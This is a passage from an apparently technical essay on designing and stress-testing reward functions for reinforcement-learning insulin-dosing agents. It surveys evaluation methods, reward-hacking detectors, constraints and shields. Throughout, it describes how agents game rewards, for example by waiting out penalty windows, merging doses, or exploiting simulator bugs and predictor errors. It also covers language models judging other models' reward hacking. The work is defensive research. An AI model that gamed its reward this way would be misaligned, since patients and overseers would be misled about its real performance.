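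Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time in the group with TAC and 20 percent in the group without it (p = 0.042). The TAC group also reported a 30 percent lower workload. TAC seems to have helped even though it is a single number summarizing returns that people could already see. The groups had only five and six people, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

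The work was still tedious, and people made an average of 44 adjustments with TAC and 50 without it. The researchers therefore developed Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the score that lets a computer adjust the weights. It matched or beat the standard way of learning a reward from preferences in three simulated tasks. In the user study, the researchers assumed that the eight terms were enough to express what the expert wanted, and adjusting the weights cannot make up for a missing term.

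### Rewards written by a language model

A hospital could also describe its goals in plain language and have a language model write the reward. In September 2026, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill tested this in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, using the insulin, traffic and COVID-19 tasks that Pan and colleagues had used. They compared it with their own method, Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), which produces a reward without running the simulator.

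In EARS, two language models, one playing the stakeholder and the other a facilitator, hold a structured conversation to choose a small set of measurable features, then write code for each. EARS then generates pairs of hypothetical trajectories, each given as a list of feature totals, such as the amount of insulin and the hours at high glucose. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. A labeller picks the better one, and EARS fits the feature weights to these choices.

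For one insulin objective, the hidden true reward combined health risk with a penalty on insulin and a huge penalty for death. A language model turned a summary of this reward into the kind of description a careful person might write. When a model wrote the reward directly from that description, the average TAC against the true reward was 0.27 (standard error 0.29), compared with 0.85 (standard error 0.10) when EARS used the same description to label preferences. Each average comes from only three runs.

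Even with a more detailed description that stated how glucose risk and insulin should trade off, the direct method scored 0.21, compared with 0.84 for EARS. Comparing outcomes two at a time may be easier than writing a whole formula with the right weights.

The gap was smaller for a second insulin objective, which put the cost of treatment first. With the realistic description, direct writing scored 0.79 and EARS 0.89. On one traffic objective, EARS did worse than direct writing and scored close to zero.

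The choice of features also affected EARS's performance. In a separate test with preferences from the true reward, EARS scored 0.74 on the health objective with its designed features but only 0.44 with the simulator's raw variables.

A language model labelled the preferences in the main comparison, and no clinician took part. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they don't yet know whether people can judge invented trajectories, some of which may be physically impossible. They didn't train agents on the resulting rewards, so the experiment measures agreement on 500 existing trajectories, not how a patient would fare.

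### Tuning a reward to one algorithm

Designers more often train an agent, look at what it does, adjust the reward and try again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92 percent of 24 surveyed practitioners had designed their latest reward this way. A reward designed like this may suit only the algorithm used to develop it.

Booth and colleagues trained agents on the Hungry-Thirsty task with 5,196 reward functions, each made of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They ranked the reward functions by how long the agents went without hunger. The rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07.

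Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. One reward gave a score of 232,055 with DDQN, a version of the deep Q-network, and 107 with A2C. The researchers chose this reward because the gap was so large. In 30 further runs, the averages implied by their reported intervals were about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C, still a ninefold difference.

They then asked 30 experts to design a reward for the task. Twenty-two of them tried several rewards and ended with one that was valid at least in the easier layouts of the grid. Fifteen of these had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. More worryingly, 16 of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout.

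Most of the experts had judged how good each situation was on its own, without considering how the rewards would add up. One gave the top score to being neither hungry nor thirsty, but also gave 0.3 points for being hungry and not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. A designer who sets the penalty for one repeated injection without adding up the rewards and penalties over a day can make the same mistake.

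Khamesian and colleagues don't describe how they chose GUIDE's coefficients. They used the same coefficients for every algorithm, but if they tuned them with one of those algorithms, the comparison isn't fair, and part of that algorithm's lead in time in range could come from the tuning.

### Days that nobody scored

Comparisons with people's judgments cover only the trajectories someone thought to include. The reward based on Magni risk had a perfect TAC of 1 on the four days above. Suppose there were a fifth day, E, on which the agent alternated snacks and injections every hour, day and night, and held glucose at 139. The Magni risk would be practically zero, so the reward would rank E above A. Most patients would rank E below A, because they would have to wake every hour of the night.

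Adding this one comparison, without changing either formula, lowers the Magni reward's TAC from 1 to 0.67. If each of the 23 repeated actions loses 1,000 points, GUIDE's reward ranks the new pair correctly and its TAC rises from 0.6 to the same 0.67.

An agent trained on the Magni reward alone would also tend towards days like E, because no day can score higher. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and Abate, 2024) studies this problem for rewards learned from data. A learned reward can be accurate on the data and still produce a policy far worse than the best one, because training moves the agent towards situations that were rare or absent in the data.

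Muslimani and colleagues recommend using a varied set of trajectories, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid task, scores from 12 such trajectories closely tracked those from 1,200, but a day of glucose control can go wrong in many more ways. The designer should also include suspected exploits, such as a single 15-unit dose or an injection delayed until just past a time limit.

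Even on an established benchmark, a policy can score well while behaving strangely. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model designs rewards by trial and error. One of them, CARD, checks before training that a new reward ranks successful trajectories from earlier rounds above failed ones. Two of the researchers also watched simulated humanoid robots that these systems had trained. Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A hand-written policy that hopped along facing backwards scored about as well. A set of ordinary successes and failures would probably not include such a policy.

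## Checks after training: what the policy responds to

Ranking imagined days tests the reward function but can't show which terms a trained agent has learned to follow. That also depends on the simulator, the algorithm and the length of training, so the designer has to examine the trained agent as well.

### Logging each term

The easiest check is to record each reward term separately while the agent runs and add up its discounted total over the day. GUIDE's program already calculates all six terms, so this takes a few lines of code and no new training. If the meal rules turned out to add 3,000 points a day, someone should find out how the agent collects them.

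Small totals are harder to interpret, because a term with a small share of the return can still determine which action the agent chooses when two are about equally good for glucose. A penalty that works perfectly never appears in the log. For example, if a 1,000-point penalty stops the agent from ever repeating an action, the repetition term's share of the return is zero, even though it affects the agent's behaviour all day.

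In Rathore's log for the insulin-sparing agent, the penalty for low blood glucose was near zero because the agent caused no lows, and the penalty for insulin was far smaller than under the rule-based controller. We therefore can't tell from the log whether these two penalties made the agent give so little insulin.

### Retraining without a term

A more direct test is to remove a term, train again and compare the behaviour. *I2C-GRPO* (2026) does this for a system that sorts alerts about denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic. Its reward has a main term for useful insights and smaller bonuses for correct format and for asking questions. Without the main term, the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.31 on both test sets. According to the paper, this is because the remaining bonuses mainly reward asking questions. Without the question bonus, the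 scores were 0.77 and 0.79, also lower than with the full reward.

The run without the main term shows what an agent learns from the small terms alone. An agent trained only on GUIDE's five rule terms might do nothing all day, or it might let glucose fall to collect a bonus for treating the low. Either result would help a designer predict how the agent will act when the glucose term has little effect on a decision.

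Removing rules one at a time can hide the effect of rules that overlap. Suppose a second bolus would add 600 points to the glucose score, but the repetition rule subtracts 700 points for it and an insulin rule subtracts 800. If the designer removes either rule, the other penalty still exceeds the gain, so both rules would appear to have no effect. The designer therefore also needs a run with all the rules removed. Each version needs several random seeds, because two agents trained on the same reward can behave differently by chance.

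### Sweeping a weight

The designer can also multiply a rule's penalty by several factors, retrain the agent with each one, and plot the clinical results against how often the agent breaks the rule. The table uses an invented patient who has eight chances a day to benefit from a repeated action. The glucose gains are 100, 200, 350, 529, 700, 900, 1,135 and 1,400 points, and the agent repeats an action only when the gain exceeds the penalty.

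| Penalty per repeat | Repeats per day | Glucose score lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 250 | 6 | 300 |
| 500 | 5 | 650 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,779 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 5,314 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 500 prevents three repeats, at an average loss of 217 points each. Raising it from 500 to 1,000 prevents three more, but at an average loss of 710 points each. One of those three is a second snack at a glucose of 65, which would have gained 529 points. A clinician who saw this would probably want a penalty closer to 500.

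In a real sweep, the designer should plot time in range, time below 70 and time below 54 instead of points, because the points come from the reward under test. The plot should also include time above 180. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared glucose controllers on simulated patients. Two controllers designed for safety reduced lows in adults but left glucose too high for much more of the time.

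Their own controller subtracts a penalty for predicted risk during training. When it acts, it also rejects any dose whose predicted risk exceeds a limit, if a safer option exists. Varying the penalty alone might therefore show little change, because the limit already blocks the riskiest doses.

Dose sizes and timing can reveal gaming that a count of violations would miss. If repeats become rarer while the average dose grows, the agent may be combining two injections into one. If many injections come just after 180 minutes, it may be waiting for a penalty to expire.

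Zhao argues that a credible stress test should identify the region in which a policy remains acceptable. For GUIDE, that could be the range of repetition penalties within which the agent meets the goals for time in range and low blood glucose.

### A separate value for every term

Retraining shows how a term changes the agent's behaviour overall, but not why the agent made a particular decision. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to explain individual decisions. Many agents learn one value for each action, an estimate of the return from taking it now and following the policy afterwards. The agent in this paper learns a separate value for each reward term for every action, and these add up to the action's usual total.

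The separate values for each reward term must all be calculated for the same future actions. An older method calculates each term's value as if the agent will next do whatever is best for that term alone. In a small grid world, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that an agent trained this way stood next to a treasure and walked into a wall until the episode ended. Its value for gold was calculated as if it could still fetch some gold bars, although it never did. Their own method calculates every term's value using the next action with the highest total value. They prove that the values become correct when the agent can store a separate number for every state and action, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

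The values below are invented. A GUIDE agent recommended a snack an hour ago, glucose is still 65 mg/dL, and the agent now chooses to do nothing. Each value is the agent's estimate of the discounted points from one reward term over the rest of the day.

| Term | Do nothing | Second snack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 8,700 | 9,400 | −700 |
| Meals | −50 | −250 | +200 |
| Insulin | −100 | −120 | +20 |
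| Sleep | −40 | −40 | 0 |
| Stability | 280 | 300 | −20 |
| Repetition | −600 | −1,500 | +900 |
| Total | 8,190 | 7,790 | +400 |

Together, the glucose and stability terms favour the snack by 720 points. Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set of terms favouring the chosen action, here doing nothing, that outweighs this. They call that set a minimal sufficient explanation. The repetition term is enough by itself, since it favours doing nothing by 900 points. Without it, the snack would win by 500 points, whereas removing the meal term would still leave doing nothing ahead by 200. The repetition rule is therefore the reason the policy withholds a snack that the patient needs.

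Juozapaitis and colleagues applied the method to an agent that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. To their surprise, shaping terms for speed and distance from the pad determined almost all of its decisions, and the crash penalty had hardly any influence, even close to the ground.

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the idea to actor-critic algorithms like GUIDE's, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. The value network gets one output for each reward term. A basic version performed worse than ordinary SAC, but with two corrections to the training procedure it matched or slightly beat SAC across eight tasks.

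They also measure each term's *influence*, which is how much leaving that term out changes the direction in which training pushes an action. A term can have a large value and almost no influence if it is nearly the same for every action. Influence helped them diagnose a two-legged robot that learned to stand still. Early in training, the penalty for falling dominated the reward for moving forward. When they started that penalty at 1 percent of its weight and raised it gradually, the robot made more progress early on.

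Learned values can be wrong. Both research groups found positive predictions for terms that can only subtract points. A single total would have hidden this error. GUIDE's designers could estimate these values without a network by saving a simulated state, running the rest of the day from it many times with each action, and averaging the points from each term.

Even accurate values describe only the agent's current policy. An agent retrained without the repetition penalty would also act differently later in the day, so MacGlashan and colleagues caution that the values do not predict what it would do. The values also leave out the imitation term in TD3-BC and CQL-BC, which may explain why one of those agents picks an action with a lower total.

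The designer can measure dominance by repeating this comparison at every decision over many simulated days, recording how often the rule terms reverse the choice that is best for glucose and how many glucose points each reversal loses.

### Training harder

An agent may fail to exploit a fault in the reward simply because it hasn't trained enough to find it. In their study of misspecified rewards, Pan and colleagues tested other changes besides larger networks. When they let cars control their acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. In the COVID-19 task, giving the agent more test results also left the proxy reward about the same and slightly lowered the true reward. Checking only the proxy reward would not have revealed either problem.

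Some of the Riverraid agents, which earned reward for surviving without shooting, found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of a level while the game continued. They could then survive without flying or shooting.

GUIDE's offline agents trained for 10,000 updates and its online agents for 20 epochs per person. A stress test could use ten times as many updates, larger networks and more starting states. Warning signs would include a higher total reward combined with more time with low blood glucose, larger doses, or more injections just past a time limit.

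Khamesian and colleagues already trained five agents per person on the same reward, but they report only the clinical results. CQL-BC kept glucose in range much more than SAC did. If SAC earned the higher total reward, it was gaining reward from the rule terms while controlling glucose less well. If it earned less, it was probably worse at maximising the reward. Publishing the average total reward for each algorithm would help distinguish these cases.

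### Comparing the agent with a trusted policy

The automatic detectors that Pan and colleagues tested compare a new policy with a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable. A detector runs the new policy and measures at regular intervals how differently the trusted policy would have acted in the same situation. Its score is either the average or the range of these differences.

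Detector accuracy is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad policy a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 50 percent. The table shows two detectors, one using the average Jensen–Shannon divergence and the other using the range of the Hellinger distance. Both quantities are measures of difference.

| Task and error in the proxy | Policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Range Hellinger |
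|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weight | 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, wrong scope | 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, wrong ontology | 23 | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weight | 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, wrong ontology | 13 | 45.2% | 88.1% |

The COVID-19 task had six bad policies and seven good ones, or 42 pairs. The first detector ranked 19 pairs correctly and the second ranked 37 correctly. An average can hide abnormal behavior at a few important moments, which may be why the range worked better there. But a designer wouldn't know in advance which detector to use, and there were very few policies. Pan and colleagues did not test detectors on the glucose task.

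Comparing the two policies' actions step by step has the same weakness as the action penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, because small differences can add up over a day. A detector would probably work better if it compared the glucose levels the policies reach.

A good policy may also differ greatly from the trusted one. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares a safe policy, a reward-hacking policy and one trained on the true reward in small grid worlds. It subtracts a penalty for distance from the safe policy and looks for a penalty weight that ranks the one trained on the true reward above the other two. In many cases no such weight exists. GUIDE's agent is supposed to improve on what patients do now, so distance from their habits can't by itself distinguish improvement from gaming.

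Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combined six detectors across 15 environments. In 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the system caught 81.7 percent of the hacking, and 78.4 percent of its warnings were correct. Two of the detectors compare the proxy with the true reward, which a designer usually can't measure. Another learns common sequences of three actions from normal episodes and flags unusual ones. GUIDE's designers could build this detector from patient records, but it would also flag new routines that are helpful.

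The newest results come from *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), which had six language models read 5,021 records of other models' work and judge whether each involved reward hacking. The best reached an AUROC of 96.2 percent. But the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two sets of long records involving many tool calls. The benchmark contains no control policies like GUIDE's, so it doesn't show whether a language model could spot gaming in a day of glucose readings and doses.

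### What GUIDE's evaluation shows

Khamesian and colleagues tested each algorithm on simulated days for 25 people. The table gives averages for their best algorithm, random actions and the patients' own records. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean, so a higher figure means larger swings.

| | Time in range | Time below 70 | Coefficient of variation |
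|---|---|---|---|
| CQL-BC | 85.5% | 0.5% | 15.2% |
| Random actions | 61.8% | 5.9% | 20.7% |
| Patients' records | 77.4% | 1.4% | 29.1% |

CQL-BC and the random policy ran in the same simulator, so the gap between them is good evidence that the agent learned to control simulated glucose. But training on this reward didn't guarantee that. After correction for multiple comparisons, time in range did not differ significantly between SAC trained online and random actions (p = 0.23).

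The comparison with the patients' records is much weaker, and Khamesian and colleagues present it only as context. Glucose varied less in the simulator, under random snacks and injections, than in real life, where the patients had automated pumps. This suggests that the simulator understates how much glucose varies. A predictor trained to minimise its error tends to forecast an average course and leave out sudden swings.

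Time in range can rise when glucose varies less, even if treatment is no better. If readings followed a bell curve centered on 150 mg/dL, reducing the coefficient of variation from 29.1 to 20.7 percent would raise time in range from about 72 to 83 percent. That gain of about 11 points is larger than the 8-point difference between CQL-BC and the patients' records.

The averages also don't show the large differences between people. With CQL-BC, four of the 25 people were in range 70 percent of the time or less, and results varied more from person to person than they did in the records.

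The evaluation uses little of each person's record. It takes ten starting points per person, spaced an hour apart, from the last 4 percent of the record, each with a six-hour history. If the ten are consecutive, they and their histories cover only 15 hours of real data.

The evaluation uses starting points that are new to the agent but the same glucose predictor it trained with, so any predictor error it learned to exploit would raise its score here too. Kwon and colleagues found, across eight algorithms and three age groups, that policies which met safety limits on their training patients often violated those limits on new patients. A GUIDE agent trains for one person, but it would face a similar change when it moved from the predictor to that person's body.

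Khamesian and colleagues also compared CQL-BC's behaviour with each patient's past behaviour. They summarised each of the two with six numbers: the frequency of meals and of injections, their average amounts, and the average gaps between meals and between injections. For the 24 people with complete data, the mean cosine similarity between the two sets of numbers was 0.87, where 1 means that both sets have the same proportions.

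This measure is easy to score well on. For example, suppose an invented patient eats four times a day (40 grams, four hours apart) and injects six times (5 units, three hours apart). If the features stay in these units, an agent that injects twice as often at half the spacing has a similarity of 0.99. An agent that chooses among its three options and their amounts at random scores about 0.97. Khamesian and colleagues don't describe rescaling the features or report a score for the random policy, so it's hard to judge what 0.87 means.

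Their second measure, the mean relative difference, shows a much looser match. Features differed from the patient's past values by 84 percent on average. One patient had a cosine similarity of 0.94 even though the features differed by an average of 125 percent. Neither measure includes the glucose level at which an action took place, so an injection at 60 mg/dL counts the same as one at 250 mg/dL.

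### Runs that would test the dominance claim

None of these results tests the statement that GUIDE's coefficients preserve the dominance of the glucose objective. Khamesian and colleagues report no returns for individual terms and no agent trained without the rules. High time in range is compatible with rules that seldom matter, rules that help, and rules that block useful treatment in a few dangerous situations. These additions would help to separate the possibilities:

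| Addition | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Log all six terms for the existing agents | Bonuses the agents collect and penalties they still incur |
| Train on glucose alone | What the rules change in total |
| Remove each rule group in turn | Which group causes the change, unless rules overlap |
| Multiply all the rules by 0.25, 0.5, 2 and 4 | Whether the policy is sensitive to the chosen weights |
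| Compare per-term values when glucose is 65 an hour after a snack | Whether a rule blocks a needed second snack |
| Train ten times longer | Gaming that short training missed |
| Test the agents in a separately trained predictor | How much of the score depends on one predictor's errors |
| Run a do-nothing policy and the patients' recorded actions in the simulator | Fairer baselines than random actions and real-life records |

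The runs on glucose alone, with one group removed, and with different weights require ten new reward functions in total. For one algorithm and 25 people, that is 250 training runs per random seed. The offline algorithms learn from stored experience, so the designers could keep the same simulated days and recalculate only the rewards. Any change in behaviour beyond the variation between seeds would then come from the reward rather than the training data.

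The claim would have good support if the glucose-only agent and the full agent nearly always made the same choice, and differed only where the choice made little difference to glucose control. Similar average time in range would not be enough, because an untreated low lasting an hour lowers a day's time in range by only about 4 percentage points.

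## Alternatives to adding a penalty

If tests like these showed that a rule was preventing useful doses, the designer could lower its penalty and retrain the agent, or remove the rule from the sum. This section describes several ways to remove it, using as an example a rule that forbids a second bolus within three hours of the first to prevent insulin stacking. The exploits described for each method are inferred from how the method works, not taken from reports of trained agents.

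### A limit instead of a penalty

A constrained problem keeps the glucose reward and the rule apart. The designer writes a cost c, which is 1 when the agent gives an early second bolus and 0 otherwise, and chooses a limit d. The agent then has to

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

E stands for the expected value and r for the glucose reward. Without the discount, a limit of 0.1 per day allows an average of one early bolus every ten days.

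A clinician can discuss a limit stated in boluses more easily than a penalty stated in points. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) make this argument with a program that predicts job applicants' ability from their résumés. They wanted the average prediction errors for two groups to differ by no more than 0.1. A penalty on the difference could achieve this, but they needed 1,000 simulated data sets to find the right weight. Halving the weight left too large a difference, and doubling it made the predictions needlessly inaccurate.

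A cost limit is easy to judge only if the cost has a natural unit. Kwon and colleagues gave their agents a cost limit of 100, where the cost is a weighted score of glucose risk. Under the formula in their appendix, a steady glucose level of 230 mg/dL adds 0.35 to the cost per five-minute step, or about 101 over a day. Few readers would guess from the number 100 that the limit, before discounting, allows nearly a whole day at 230 mg/dL.

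Many algorithms solve the constrained problem with a Lagrange multiplier, λ (lambda). They train the agent on r − λc for a while, measure its average cost C, and then update the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (C − d))

The step size η (eta) sets how fast λ changes. λ rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls towards zero when the agent stays below it.

The table applies this to the invented patient from the penalty sweep, who has eight chances a day to gain between 100 and 1,400 points. Here each gain comes from an early second bolus, the limit is two of these boluses a day, and η is 100.

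| Round | λ | Early boluses per day | Excess over the limit | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 600 |
| 2 | 600 | 4 | 2 | 800 |
| 3 | 800 | 3 | 1 | 900 |
| 4 | 900 | 2 | 0 | 900 |

The multiplier is a penalty weight that the algorithm tunes, in this case to 900 points per early bolus. The agent weighs this penalty against glucose control like any other, so it learns the same policy as it would if a designer had written 900 into the reward.

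Tuning λ does help when patients differ. If each early bolus helped this patient twice as much, λ would rise to 1,800 and the agent would still give two a day. But staying within the limit would then lower the patient's glucose score by twice as much. A fixed penalty instead caps the glucose score the agent gives up for each avoided bolus and lets the number of boluses vary.

Because the limit applies to an average, it permits individual violations. A limit of 0.1 early boluses per day allows one every ten days, but also three on the same afternoon once a month, when the doses would overlap. Discounting loosens the limit further, since with GUIDE's γ an early bolus in the last hour of the day counts as only 0.63 of a violation. Setting d to zero would forbid early boluses in principle, but the average cost can never fall below zero, so λ could only rise and the penalty would again become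 very large.

The agent gains nothing by staying below the limit, so it will use the whole allowance whenever an early bolus increases the glucose reward at all. It can also stay within the limit in the same ways it would game a penalty, by waiting until minute 180 or by giving one large dose instead of two.

### Limits that fail on new patients

Kwon and colleagues tested eight algorithms for constrained problems. For each combination of age group and type of diabetes treatment, they trained each algorithm on one virtual patient, then tested the policy on nine others from the same group. They give a time in range above 80 percent and a risk index below 5 as examples of a safe result.

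Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the patients they had trained on, but all seven missed both on the new patients. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. PPO-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, fell from 85.3 to 75.2 percent. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, reached only 37 percent even on its training patients, so adding a constraint doesn't guarantee that training will find a good policy.

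Training on one patient makes this a severe test. More variety in training might narrow the gap but wouldn't remove its cause. The algorithm tunes λ to how often the training patient's glucose becomes unsafe, and the tuning stops when training ends. A patient who is more sensitive to insulin then gets doses that were safe for the training patient but may now be too high.

### A test before the policy changes

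Thomas and colleagues deal with part of this problem by designing algorithms that return a new policy only if the data support its safety. They call these algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

The insulin experiment used one simulated adult who ate three meals a day and took a bolus before each. A standard formula calculated each dose from current glucose, the size of the meal and two personal settings. A doctor supplied a range for each setting, and the patient used a random pair of values from those ranges each day. The algorithm then considered 27 narrower ranges as possible improvements.

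The algorithm used the recorded days to estimate how much low glucose each candidate range would cause, giving more weight to days whose settings the candidate would use more often. It kept a candidate only if Student's t-test supported the claim that low glucose would be no more prevalent than under the doctor's original range. Of these, it picked the one with the highest predicted reward. If no candidate passed the test, it returned "No Solution Found" and the doctor's range stayed in use.

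Without the test, the same algorithm often chose settings that increased low glucose, even though its reward penalised readings below the ideal level twice as heavily as readings equally far above it. With the test, the algorithm never made low glucose more prevalent in 200 trials, partly because a rough model of the patient made the estimates more precise. With the test but without the model, the algorithm sometimes accepted a harmful change, but in well under 5 percent of trials.

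Testing delayed new settings. The untested algorithm needed about 75 days of data before 95 percent of its choices were safe, while the tested one began to return new settings regularly after 100 to 150 days. With six months of data, the tested algorithm nearly always found an improvement. When a later version of the work appeared in *Science*, Stanford University (2019) reported that the group wasn't ready to try the insulin algorithm on real people.

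Philip Thomas described the condition to UMass Amherst as an instruction to the machine: "don't make changes that would increase the frequency of hypoglycemia". This is a comparison of averages, so a policy that passes can still cause a severe low on a particular day. If the doctor's range already causes many lows, a candidate that causes just as many also passes. Thomas and colleagues note that a fixed limit can replace the comparison.

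To apply this to the bolus rule, the designer would score each day −1 if it contained an early second bolus and 0 if it didn't, and choose how much risk of wrongly approving a policy to accept. The algorithm would also need records from a period when dosing varied. Because the test would check only for early second boluses, a policy could pass by replacing two doses with one large one.

The designer can also defeat the test unintentionally by running it repeatedly on the same data. The algorithm divides its 5 percent risk of error among all the comparisons it makes in one run. If no candidate passes and the designer tries 27 more, the second run adds its own risk. After 14 runs with independent errors, the chance of at least one wrong approval could exceed half.

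### Shields

A shield is a program that checks each action the agent chooses before it is carried out. For the bolus rule, it could block any bolus within 180 minutes of the last, whatever the agent has learned. The designer has to specify which boluses count and what should happen when one is blocked, such as doing nothing, but does not have to choose a penalty weight.

The shield blocks a dose that would cause low blood glucose, but it also blocks one the patient needs because lunch was larger than expected. An agent trained without the shield might learn to give 5 units for a meal and 5 more an hour later. The shield would then block the second dose and leave the meal half covered. An agent trained with the shield might learn to give all 10 units at once, because it couldn't inject again an hour later.

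Kwon and colleagues tested a shield with fixed rules based on current glucose rather than the spacing of doses. Below 70 mg/dL, the shield forced the patient to eat and blocked insulin. Above 250 mg/dL, it forced a correction bolus if less than 2 units of insulin were still active. It also blocked boluses when glucose was below 100 mg/dL and falling. The table compares this shield with a predictive one for two of the algorithms in type 1 diabetes. CPO is a constrained algorithm that adjusts its policy in small steps meant to respect the limit.

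| Algorithm and shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, no shield | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| CPO, fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| CPO, predictive | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lag, no shield | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| PPO-Lag, fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| PPO-Lag, predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

The fixed rules reduced lows for all eight algorithms, more than the predictive shield did, but they also raised the overall risk index for all eight. Kwon and colleagues attribute much of the harm to a cycle in which a forced correction overshoots, glucose drops too far, and a forced snack raises it again. A shield that only blocked early boluses would not start that cycle, so these results are not direct evidence against one.

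The predictive shield serves the purpose of the three-hour rule more directly by checking predicted glucose instead of the time since the last bolus. It takes the boluses that the agent is most likely to choose, combines each with every possible meal size, and predicts glucose for the next two hours. It flags an action if the predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold. When glucose is 160 mg/dL an hour after the last bolus, for example, the shield would accept a second dose if enough lunch was still being absorbed to keep the forecast above 80, but flag it if the forecast fell to 65.

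The shield makes a flagged action less likely but doesn't forbid it. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of the action's probability, with the number chosen separately for each algorithm. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 99 percent to a flagged bolus and 1 percent to a safe alternative. If it draws its action at random from the adjusted probabilities, it would still give the bolus 40 percent of the time after a subtraction of 5, and about once in 33,000 decisions after a subtraction of 15. The shield is therefore also a penalty, applied when the agent chooses an action instead of during training.

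As the paper describes it, the shield also doesn't distinguish a sensible correction from one that would end in low glucose when glucose is high, which is when an agent is most likely to choose a second bolus. At 300 mg/dL, the forecast stays above the upper threshold for a while under every option, so the shield flags every action it checks and subtracts the same amount from each. The code may handle this case differently.

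The results are still good, but they vary by patient group. The headline gains in time in range, 14.2 percentage points for PPO-Lag and 13.5 for CPO, come from simulated patients with type 2 diabetes who use a pump. In type 1 diabetes, the same two algorithms gained about 5 to 8 points. For type 2 patients without a pump, PPO-Lag gained 4.5 points, but glucose swings grew larger. The shield barely helped PCPO in type 1 diabetes because it can only select from the underlying policy's candidate actions.

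### When the forecast is wrong

Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee for the predictive shield. It assumes that, with a probability of at least 95 percent, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL during the two hours. If the shield accepts only actions whose forecast stays above 80 mg/dL, real glucose will stay above 70 mg/dL with the same probability. This follows because glucose must be above 70 when the forecast is above 80 and at most 10 too high.

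The guarantee assumes that the largest overestimate in two hours stays within the 10 mg/dL margin, which is harder than keeping the average error there. On unseen patients, the average forecast error ranged from about 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 for children with type 1. For adults with type 1 it was about 13, already more than the margin. Unless nearly all the errors were underestimates, the guarantee would often not apply to patients with type 1 diabetes.

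If the lowest glucose forecast after a second bolus is 85 and that forecast is 30 too high, the shield accepts a dose that takes the patient to 55. If the forecast is too low, the shield can withhold insulin that the patient needs. Unannounced meals and acute stress could cause either error, and the paper lists both as cases the forecasts may not handle. Kwon and colleagues switch the forecast check off when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors in that range made the shield recommend food repeatedly. The shield's next protection starts below 60, where it strongly favours a snack and penalises insulin. Their simulator separately blocks boluses when glucose is below 70, but a real system would need its own block.

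GUIDE uses a glucose predictor as its simulator, so its agent may learn to recommend doses that the predictor misjudges. A shield built from the same predictor would make the same mistake and allow those doses. The shield would need a predictor trained separately, preferably on different data.

### Glucose first, rules second

Strict priority ranks glucose control above the rule. The designer first finds M*, the highest glucose return that any policy can earn. Then, among the policies that earn at least M* − s, the designer picks the one with the fewest early second boluses. The slack s is the most glucose return that the designer is willing to give up for the rule.

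Under strict priority with a slack of 650 points a day, the invented patient would skip the three early boluses worth 100, 200 and 350 points and keep the other five. A penalty of 500 per bolus gave the same result in the sweep. However, a penalty of 1,000 lowered that patient's glucose score by 2,779 points and would lower it further if there were more boluses to prevent, whereas strict priority limits the loss to 650 points however many there are.

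With no slack, the rule only breaks ties. It would then have little effect, because exact ties are rare and an algorithm that estimates returns can't reliably recognise them.

Ranking the objectives, with some slack on glucose, reverses the constrained problem by setting a floor under the glucose return and minimising boluses. It has the same weakness, because the floor applies to an average. On GUIDE's scale, spending about 40 minutes at 60 mg/dL instead of 75 also loses 650 points, so a policy could count as "nearly best" on glucose and still include a dangerous low. The designer could prevent this by ranking time below 70 first, overall glucose second and the bolus rule third. A policy could still replace two doses with a single large one if the extra risk fitted within the slack.

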